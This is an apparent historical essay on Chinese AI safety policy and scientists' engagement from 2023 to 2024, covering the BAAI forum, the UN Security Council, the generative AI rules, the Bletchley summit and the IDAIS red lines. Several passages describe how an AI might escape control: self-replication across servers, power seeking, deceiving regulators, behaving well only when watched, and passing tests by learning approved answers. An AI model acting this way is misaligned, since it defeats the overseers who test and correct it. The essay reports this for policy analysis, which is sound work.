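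The forum had speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, the University of California, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke by video. Global Times (2023), a Party-owned newspaper, reported that he called for worldwide cooperation on guardrails and praised China's AI talent, which he thought alignment research needed. In the closing speech, Hinton explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than he had once expected and why people might find it hard to control. The wider conference also had sceptics. Synced (2023) lists among its speakers Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had openly opposed the March letter.

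Huang spoke about how hard it is to control something more intelligent than its makers. He argued that people knew too little about how to build safe AI to close the discussion. His position was more cautious than in 2015 and 2018.

Yao spoke with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI. They discussed how an AI system's decisions could reflect everyone's interests, and how countries could agree to cooperate before starting an AGI arms race. Russell was most worried about the seemingly unrestrained competition between technology companies. In Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Yao argues that people must solve their own problems before they can think about how to control AI. This is a serious difficulty for alignment, because engineers cannot build a system that follows human interests if people have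 not settled what to do when those interests conflict.

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chair, was less alarmed. He told Knight (2023), a reporter for WIRED, that there would "definitely" be more work on alignment, but that BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks and that "smarter models can actually make things safer." BAAI did not become a major producer of safety research, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. It mattered in 2023 because it hosted a one-day forum in Beijing, almost five months before the Bletchley Park summit, where Chinese scientists discussed loss of control with the people building the most advanced systems.

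Technical work was growing elsewhere. Since May a Peking University group called PAIR Lab had released free software for training safer models. One of its methods added safety as a constraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. The group's model, Beaver, did better on safety measures than Stanford's Alpaca. In July researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University published CValues, a Chinese-language test of how well models follow human values. ChatGPT had the highest safety score, ahead of nine Chinese models. CValues defined safety as the absence of harmful or risky content in answers, whereas Huang had described a loss of control.

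### Extinction at the Security Council

Zeng took the argument to the United Nations on 18 July 2023, at the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI (its 9381st meeting overall). Singer and colleagues date the meeting to 18 October in a footnote, which cannot be right because Concordia AI's newsletter covered it that summer.

Zeng told the council that AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". He argued that if people built something far more intelligent than themselves, they would have given it no practical reason to protect them, and that finding a solution might take decades. His argument fills part of the gap in Gao and Huang's paper because it gives a reason not to assume that such a system would be benevolent, though it doesn't show that the system would be hostile. As in his May interview, he doubted that current generative models were truly intelligent, and he said AI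 should never pretend to be human. He asked the council to set up a working group on near-term and long-term dangers and to ensure that people keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

Zeng spoke as an expert. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, did not go as far in his own speech. He called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" and wanted warning systems, better testing, and a guarantee that people could "press the stop button at critical moments." He also worried about terrorists misusing AI. His call for a stop button fits the engineering meaning of "controllable" better than the sovereignty meaning, so it was firmer evidence of official interest in loss of control than the older stock phrase. In the same speech he defended China's freedom to develop AI, accusing an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' progress.

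### The generative AI rules, from April to July

The CAC had meanwhile been writing rules for chatbots. It published a draft on 11 April and the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 13 July, five days before the Security Council met. The final version differs from the draft in several places. Three months was quick even for the CAC, which had taken about ten months over the deepfake rules.

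| Subject | April draft | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take measures to improve it in these respects |
| Banned content that a model has produced | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not happen again | Act promptly, including by retraining, with no three-month limit |
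| Scope | Covers development as well as use of services for the public | Leaves out research, and apparently internal business use, that the public cannot access |
| Support for industry | Brief encouragement | Two articles on development (5 and 6), including home-grown algorithms and chips |
| General principle | No equal weighting of development and safety/security | Equal emphasis on development and safety/security |
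| Issuing bodies | CAC alone | CAC, then the planning commission (NDRC), then five others including MOST |

The changes to the first two clauses mattered most to developers. A language model produces likely sequences of words, so its makers cannot guarantee that each one is true, and nobody could certify the accuracy of billions of pages of training text. A company that released a chatbot would have breached the draft almost immediately. The July version requires companies to make an effort and to improve, both of which they can document.

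Chinese scholars held meetings and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft. Liang suggested in the May newspaper article that regulators should be strict in high-risk fields but require only a label on AI output used for ordinary office work and entertainment. The final rules adopted supervision by category and grade as a principle, but did not define the grades. Companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu was prominent among them, according to Singer and Sheehan. It had opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users a month before the draft came out.

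These critics had a good argument because the economy was weak. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Property investment fell by a tenth, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. In late 2022, people protested in the streets against pandemic lockdowns and the hardship they caused. The leadership wanted new industries, and Singer and Sheehan think it was ready to give up some control to get them. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who analysed the new rules, used as a title the familiar Party saying about the danger of failing to develop.

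The economy explains some of the changes better than others. The CAC would probably have had to soften the demand for true output even in a boom, because no company could meet it. The articles on development and the NDRC's signature are better evidence for the economic explanation. Neither the NDRC nor MOST had signed the rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and in Chinese bureaucracy the order of signatures reflects influence. Chatbots may also have looked less threatening than social media. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot gives each answer to one user, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does not spread the way a viral post does.

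The main purpose of the required evaluations was still content security. "Safety/security" now had equal weight with development, but the term mostly referred to what the CAC had policed since 2021. The Interim Measures did not address loss of control or other extreme risks. The scientists who had signed the CAIS statement or spoken at the BAAI forum had helped to start a discussion, but it had no visible effect on the year's most important AI regulation.

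Legal scholars went further in August. The State Council had announced in June that it planned a national AI law, and on 15 August a group of experts led by a research office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model version. Their draft would require companies to get a government permit for AI products and services on a list of the riskiest kinds. To get one, companies would have to employ people who understood human supervision of AI and show that they had technical means to keep the system safe and controllable. A person would have to be able to intervene or take over at any point while a listed service was running. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on, would also face a yearly review by an independent body made up mostly of outsiders. Most of the text was about promoting innovation, and its risk assessments were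 probably aimed mainly at privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity. The drafters had no official mandate, and Concordia AI did not count their academy among the key influences on AI policy.

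## The scientists' dialogue and the Bletchley Park summit, October and November 2023

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the first international summit on AI safety. It was to take place in November at Bletchley Park. That summer, while Chinese legal scholars worked on their model AI law, his government was deciding whether to invite China.

### Britain invites China

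Some of Britain's allies had doubts about inviting China. Britain and Japan disagreed over the question in August, according to Global Times' *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023). American and European officials would also have preferred a summit without China, according to Politico's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*. But a spokesperson for the US National Security Council later said Washington was "fine" with Chinese attendance.

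James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation on 19 September. HuffPost UK quoted him as saying that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations". The timing was awkward because the public had learned a week earlier that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which the researcher denied. Jeremy Hunt, the finance minister, said China would attend only parts of the summit. He also argued that democracies would have no influence on Chinese AI practices if they refused to talk, and that the world might end up with separate regimes for AI, as it already had for the internet.

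### Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative

On 17 October the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had posted the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), online by 20 October. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* described it as China's most comprehensive statement yet on how the world should govern AI.

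Only a few of its points concern frontier risk. China called on countries to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups from misusing AI, and wanted a system for testing AI based on risk levels. It asked developers to make their systems more predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which closely follows the Ethical Norms that Xue Lan's committee had published in 2021. The text mentions "unpredictable risks" but doesn't describe a catastrophe or explain how people might lose control.

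The points about China's standing are more detailed. China said that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It wanted developers to share AI on open-source terms, so that anyone could download and modify it. It also wanted developing countries to have a larger voice, and discussions about a new international AI body to take place within the United Nations. Another passage extends content security to foreign policy by opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order".

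Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reads the language on barriers and coercion as a response to the American chip controls. The controls were surely the target, but officials are unlikely to have drafted the whole text in the day after the new ones came out, so they were probably responding to the policy Washington had followed since October 2022. China's UN ambassador sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General on 23 October (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Beijing has traditionally preferred to discuss such matters at the UN.

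Xi announced the Initiative before Chinese and foreign scientists published their two joint texts that month, so the texts cannot have influenced it. Chinese experts may still have influenced it through earlier work, since the clause on human control had circulated in China for two years.

### Three days at Ditchley Park

On the day Xi spoke, more than twenty scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The meeting lasted until 20 October. According to Tsinghua AIR, only some participants signed the resulting joint statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, released the statement on 31 October, the day before the summit, as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West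 Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

Four of the nineteen signatories worked at mainland Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the chair of BAAI. Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang had already signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May. Yao had not, and Zhang Hongjiang had told WIRED in June that BAAI focused on more immediate risks. Both now endorsed the view that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

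The signatories were worried about misuse in the near term, because users could easily get around developers' safety filters and models might soon help terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. Their recommendations were much more specific than the one-sentence statement in May:

- Governments should require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them.
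- Governments should monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents. Independent auditors should check the most advanced developers' models and information security.
- Governments should define red lines, and if a system crosses one, its operators should immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. Developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross the lines.
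- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Government agencies should fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The Chinese and English versions differ slightly. The English uses "may" for the existential risk posed by AI systems, while the Chinese uses *jiang* (将), "will". In the English, developers should satisfy regulators about the red lines, while in the Chinese they should obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. The English recommends audits of "information security and model safety", but the Chinese uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety", so a Chinese official could read the clause as an extension of reviews the CAC already required.

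When the statement came out, Concordia AI noted that neither China's reviews of generative AI nor its registry of algorithms was aimed at frontier risk. On 11 October, a week before the meeting, TC260 had published a draft standard for the reviews, which contained no tests for frontier risk. Companies would have to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, 96% of which had to be acceptable. They would also have to put 1,000 test questions to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.

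The red lines would be hard to enforce on openly released models. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Xi's Initiative encouraged open-source release, so the scientists' demand that every copy be possible to shut down conflicted with their government's position. The statement also didn't settle where the lines should be, and the scientists returned to that question at a later meeting. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* counts five dialogues in the series so far.

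### The paper on extreme risks

On 24 October, twenty-four researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper that made the argument at greater length. The journal Science published a later version in May 2024 as "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", the title most people now know. The four Chinese co-authors were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law who also sat on the MOST expert committee that Xue chaired. Six of the co-authors, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, also signed the Ditchley statement.

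Bengio and his colleagues saw no fundamental reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Technology companies could soon afford to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and AI was already helping to write the software and collect the data for its successors. Bengio and his colleagues therefore wanted governments to take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems would outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next.

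They were most worried about autonomous systems, which can plan and act in the world to reach a goal. Someone might give such a system a harmful goal on purpose. A well-meaning developer might also do so by accident, because nobody knows how to reliably align AI with complex human values. The system might then gain people's trust, acquire money and influence, and copy itself across the world's servers so that nobody could stop it. This reasoning supplies the step missing from the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun.

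People could also lose control without any such plot. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose out to rivals that do not. Each would have a reason to hand over more decisions, even if all would prefer to keep people in charge. Because this loss of control would result from competition between companies and between states, one country's safety rules could not fully prevent it.

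The paper's best-known demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This would have been a heavy cost for Chinese companies, which were still trying to catch up with OpenAI. The co-authors also wanted regulators to test powerful models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to pause it if necessary. Until such rules existed, they called on companies to state which safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous capability.

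Russell told TIME that governments had accepted that the risks were real and were asking researchers what to do, and that the paper was an answer. Its Chinese co-authors surprised some observers. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions and demands. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports his guess that the scientists might have cleared the paper with officials first. If they did, it would show that officials tolerated the argument, not that they agreed to license or pause Chinese models.

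### Two days at Bletchley Park

Sunak defended the invitation in a speech on 26 October, in which he also quoted the May statement on extinction. He argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak, 2023). Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to him the same day asking him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her argument that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She also thought no reasonable person would expect China to honour anything it agreed at such a meeting.

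China had accepted the invitation by then, LBC reported in *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), but Sunak would not say with complete certainty that its officials would come. On 30 October Chatham House still thought Beijing might withdraw at the last minute because of the new chip controls.

The Chinese government sent Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had spoken at BAAI's conference in June, to the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI. The CAC, which wrote most of China's binding AI rules, did not lead the delegation.

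On 1 November Wu shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, at the opening session. He drew on Xi's Initiative, calling for human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. He also defended open-source release and every nation's right to develop AI. He said China was willing to increase its dialogue with all sides on AI safety.

China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration that day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the time, and some specialised systems that could cause harm. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity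 and biotechnology. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of risk, which was more direct about how a system could go wrong than anything in Xi's Initiative.

The Declaration created no duties. Its signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and they accept that each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The table compares it with the other texts from the same three weeks.

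| Subject | Scientists' paper | Ditchley statement | Xi's Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models | Required | Required, including open-source copies | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Regulators get access before release | Independent audits | A system based on levels of risk | Developers are responsible for it; states build tools and skills |
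| Keeping control | States ready to pause development | Immediate shutdown beyond red lines | AI "always remains under human control" | Names the risk, sets no measure |
| Safety spending | At least a third of AI research budgets | At least a third | No figure | No figure |

China gave up nothing by signing the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories also promised to help developing countries and to work through existing international bodies, which suited Beijing's aims. But the Chinese government had now formally accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophe by accident, and Chinese scientists could cite the declaration when they argued for safety measures at home.

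China's place on the second day was less clear. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in a ministerial meeting, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. On 3 November his ministry announced that he had attended, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Ten countries and the European Union agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate on testing new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments, or Alibaba or Tencent among the companies. This agreement was not binding either, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that nobody had made clear which models it would cover, or when.

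### Two institutes and a scientific report

Britain and the United States used the summit to present their new AI safety institutes. Sunak had announced the British one in his October speech, arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce, was to examine new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Its staff hoped to be ready for the next generation of models in 2024. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, said the US institute would put into practice an AI risk management framework that the government's standards agency had already written.

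China had no national body that examined the most capable models for catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues trace the origin of CnAISDA to this summit, where Chinese scientists and officials met governments that were building such bodies. The new institutes gave some of China's leading AI thinkers a reason to want a Chinese counterpart. An institute was also easier to propose in China than a pause or a licence, because it could study models and talk to foreigners without stopping any company's work.

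The summit also produced a plan for an international scientific report on AI safety, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. Sunak announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country at Bletchley had agreed to nominate experts, and Bengio agreed to lead the work. The report would assess what AI could do and how dangerous it might be, so that governments could debate policy from the same evidence.

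This gave Chinese experts a continuing role that did not depend on the testing agreement. Singer and colleagues count three leading Chinese scientists among those who helped to oversee the first full edition, published in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on its expert advisory panel and Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, was one of the writers, and Concordia also commented on the text. Bengio also led the second edition, published in February 2026.

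### Why China came

At the time, it was plausible that Chinese officials attended because they shared the scientists' concern about advanced AI, or because they did not want others to write the rules without them.

The state showed some signs of concern. In July China's UN ambassador had called for people to be able to stop AI systems at critical moments. In October, Wu's ministry and nine other departments finalised rules on ethics reviews in science and technology, to take effect on 1 December. Institutions doing sensitive AI research would need an ethics committee of at least seven members. Some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, would also need an independent expert review before development began. Chinese AI rules rarely required a review during research. Concordia AI thought the rules could become an important tool for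 AI safety if officials enforced them strictly.

Chinese researchers were also paying more attention to alignment. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Gao Wen and other senior scientists published a long survey of the field with three co-authors from Concordia AI. The same month, an industry alliance that four government departments had helped found announced a project called "Deep Alignment". Its leaders described aligning AI with human values as increasingly urgent. Chinese companies, however, still preferred general ethical statements to the specific safety commitments some American laboratories had made.

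The wish for status is easier to find in official words and actions. On the eve of the summit, Chinese observers told Global Times (2023) that the invitation demonstrated China's "indispensable role" and complained that the agenda was exclusive. The science ministry made a point of announcing that Wu had attended a meeting that Britain had publicly left him out of. Most of Xi's Initiative concerned rights, access and representation, and Wu repeated those themes at Bletchley. According to *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024), Chinese leaders later praised the summit repeatedly, but a government could do that for either reason.

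Drexel suggested to Henshall that China might have more calculating motives. Talks on safety could buy it time to develop its own AI, and if its leaders came to believe that chip controls had made it impossible to keep up, they might press for strict international rules to slow the Americans down. The texts of October and November give little support to the second idea. A government trying to slow the leading American laboratories would have had reason to demand binding limits on the most powerful models, as the scientists did, but Xi's Initiative asked for open access and fewer barriers.

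The two main explanations are compatible, and each fits different people best. The scientists who signed the paper and the Ditchley statement asked for demanding measures that went beyond anything their government had endorsed, which is good evidence that they were worried. The government signed a text that required nothing of it, and its official documents from those weeks give more space to China's place in the world than to loss of control.

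Experts disagreed about whether mixed motives would prevent cooperation. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thought cooperation was still possible. The United States and the Soviet Union were on bad terms when they agreed in 1968 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Drexel was more doubtful, because American diplomats had often complained that China put its rivalry with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate change and biological risks.

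## Red lines, the Third Plenum and rival plans for a Chinese safety institute, 2024

At Ditchley Park in October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists asked governments to shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, but they did not settle where the lines should be. They took up that question at the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. BAAI helped host the meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

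### Five red lines

The list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five entries, and the signatories expected to add more.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or build others as capable, without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its own power and influence unduly |
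| Assisting weapon development | A system that makes it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can, on its own, carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines |

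The ban on unapproved copying and self-improvement covers the process that Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun had described in 2021. The ban on deception helps regulators enforce the other four red lines. They would rely mostly on tests to learn whether a system could cross a line, and those tests would be useless if the system behaved well only when people were watching.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, even if it has never done it. A model that could steal from a bank over the internet would already violate the red line on cyberattacks, so its developer would have to test for that ability before release. Power seeking is harder to test for because the ban covers actions rather than abilities, and someone would have to decide when a gain in influence was undue.

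The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also proposed that countries align their rules and submit them to an international audit, with access to world markets depending on the result. This was a bold proposal for people close to the Chinese government to sign, because foreigners would have judged China's domestic rules and Chinese companies might have lost foreign customers.

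Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories. Only four people from mainland Chinese institutions had signed at Ditchley Park, but the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists thirteen for Beijing. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang signed again. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Huang joined them, along with Yang Yaodong, who leads the PAIR Lab at Peking University. Four came from business:

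- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that builds large models
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance
- Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI
- Edward Tian, chairman of the technology group AsiaInfo

In May, Zhipu became the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. This went further than an executive's signature, which does not bind a company.

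On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. The organisers had an interest in saying so, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. But the term "red line" was already acceptable in Beijing. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Premier Li Qiang had described human control over AI as a red line, according to Concordia AI's review of the year.

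In February, TC260 had finished its technical document on safety/security tests for generative AI. One passage encouraged companies to pay attention to long-term risks that closely resemble those on the scientists' list, including deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the document set no tests for them. That spring, TC260 began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard. The first draft kept the detailed tests for content but, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) points out, left out the passage on long-term risks.

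### Talks in Geneva

The Chinese and American governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, had agreed to them the previous November. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said beforehand that the agenda would include the risks of advanced AI.

The Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led China's delegation. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* says the delegation also included officials from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT. The director of the American AI safety institute took part as well, and Concordia AI infers from the list of participants that the two sides may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The White House mentioned a different subject, American concern about China's misuse of AI. The meeting exposed a practical problem for Beijing, which sent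 officials from several ministries but had no safety institute whose head could act as the American director's counterpart.

After the American national security adviser visited China in late August, both governments indicated that a second round of talks was likely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. In November Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over nuclear weapons. Zeng had asked the UN Security Council for much the same thing in July 2023. The agreement probably required little of either side, since it did not limit AI development, but it was a concrete result within a year of the two presidents' decision to talk.

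Experts had more freedom than officials but rarely met to discuss frontier risk. Concordia AI's spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted eight dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, of which only two were mainly about frontier safety. Most participants were specialists in foreign policy or the military. The long-running talks between Fu Ying's centre and Brookings produced parallel glossaries of AI terms, which were useful because much depends on how *anquan* is translated.

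### More papers and new tests

Chinese research on frontier safety expanded quickly. Concordia AI found nearly 15 papers a month with substantial Chinese authorship in the six months to May 2024, compared with 6 a month in the previous seven months. For full years, it counted about 7 a month in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The count covers only work on large models and on AI for scientific research. Output was steady during 2024, and Concordia AI thought interest might have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT.

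The spring report also identified 11 key research groups. Each needed at least one researcher who had been among the last two or three authors, usually the people who guide the work, on at least three frontier safety papers. Most of the groups were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, but ByteDance and Microsoft's Asian research arm had groups on the list too. Eight of the 11 had a leading safety researcher who had won a major conference award or ranked among the most cited scientists in the field. This suggests that established scientists were taking up the subject, though it is little evidence of the quality of their safety papers.

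By December the number of key groups had reached 24. Concordia AI took this as a sign that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. Part of the increase may be due to the method, because the later count covered more months and gave researchers longer to reach three papers. Most of the research was on alignment and robustness (a model's ability to withstand attacks and misleading inputs). Few groups studied the internal workings of frontier models, which Gao and Huang had put first among their countermeasures in 2021.

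SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a good example of the new work. Researchers put its fixed set of questions to different models, check whether the answers are harmful, and compare the results. More than 200 of the questions cover subjects such as biological and chemical harm, malware, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation. A well-protected model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, for instance.

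A test of this kind is closer to the scientists' red lines than the CAC's tests for political content are. But a refusal shows only that the model's safeguards worked for that question, not what the model could do for someone who got around them. The red line on weapons is about how much real help a system gives. To measure that, researchers would also have to test whether people could do something dangerous with the model that they could not do without it.

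Other Chinese tests mixed frontier risk with official values. The Shanghai laboratory also published FLAMES, a benchmark that checks whether models respect principles including the Chinese value of harmony. Elmgren and Guest found that FlagEval, BAAI's testing platform, marks models down for helping with cyberattacks, but also for content that is "harmful to the national image". CAICT tested whether models demanded rights for themselves or showed hostility to humanity. These questions seem to reflect worries about loss of control, and a mid-year CAICT report cited Geoffrey Hinton's fear of an AI takeover to explain why China needed an evaluation system. A dangerous model could still pass such tests if it had learned which answers were approved.

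Funding for the work was modest. The National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for its first projects on aligning large models with human values, in a programme worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000). Only two of the programme's six research directions covered safety. Sheehan observed that China's leading AI companies published relatively little on safety, while their American competitors published a good deal. This left universities and state-backed laboratories to supply most of the expertise a national institute would need.

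### The case for an institute in June and July

The first sign that China might set up such an institute came in June 2024, at BAAI's yearly conference. During a panel on AI safety, several Chinese participants responded to remarks by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute by saying they would welcome a Chinese AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues, who report the exchange, do not name the participants. Elmgren and Guest report in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that in July Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly argued for an institute that could join the growing international network.

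Company heads also talked about extreme risks at the BAAI conference. The chief executive of Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs, saying it could also cause human extinction. The head of another start-up, Moonshot AI, mentioned that a model might have intentions of its own. A year earlier, Robin Li's brief remark about loss of control had been unusual for an executive. Such remarks were now more common, but it was still hard for outsiders to see what the companies were doing about the danger.

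The World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai on 4 July. That year the government also made it a high-level meeting on global AI governance, and Li Qiang gave the opening speech. By Concordia AI's count, 15 of its 107 forums covered safety and governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before. Concordia AI hosted one of them on 5 July, with Ya-Qin Zhang among the speakers (Concordia AI, 2024). A "Shanghai Declaration" issued at the conference opposed the use of AI by terrorists and for hacking.

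In a speech that Singer and colleagues quote, Yao warned that people now knew how to make a new species far stronger than themselves. He expected great destruction, from the machines or from people who misused them, unless somebody acted. His technical proposal was "provably safe AGI". Engineers would have to show by mathematical proof, not just by testing, that a system would stay within set limits.

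Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that work on safety had fallen far behind work on capability. His remedy, which he calls the "AI-45° Law", is for the two to advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety. Nobody has a common unit for the two axes, however. A later paper from his group sorts safety techniques into three layers: rough alignment through training, methods that let people intervene in a system, and methods that let a system reflect on its own values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that this framework points to useful areas of research but does not give a detailed plan. It also notes that Zhou's laboratory does some of China's best work on dangerous capabilities.

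Gao Wen, by contrast, described AGI as a distant possibility. This was consistent with his 2021 paper, which predicted catastrophe only if AI reached a certain level. He and Yao could agree on how dangerous such a system would be and still disagree about how much money and talent China should move into safety now. Someone who expects AGI in several decades can wait for better methods, whereas Yao and Zhou wanted the balance of research to change immediately. Gao's timetable suited the government better because official policy put growth first.

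At the conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a report on AI safety as a global public good, written with several influential policy advisers. Xue Lan led the drafting. Economists call something a public good, as with clean air, if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods because they can't charge everyone who benefits. The report treats the products of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, as public goods. It recommends that governments pay for them and share them widely through international networks of safety institutions.

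This was a shrewd way to present AI safety in China, because it did not involve asking companies to slow down and it fitted Beijing's demand that rich countries share technology with poorer ones. In the same month, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping countries build their AI capacity. The proposal also gave China a practical reason to have its own safety institute, which it would need to participate fully in the networks that Xue and his colleagues had in mind.

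### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

A few days later, the Communist Party's Central Committee took up AI safety at its Third Plenum, a meeting held about once every five years to plan economic and social policy. The plenum ran from 15 to 18 July and adopted a decision with one clause on AI safety. In the Party's official English version, China should "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

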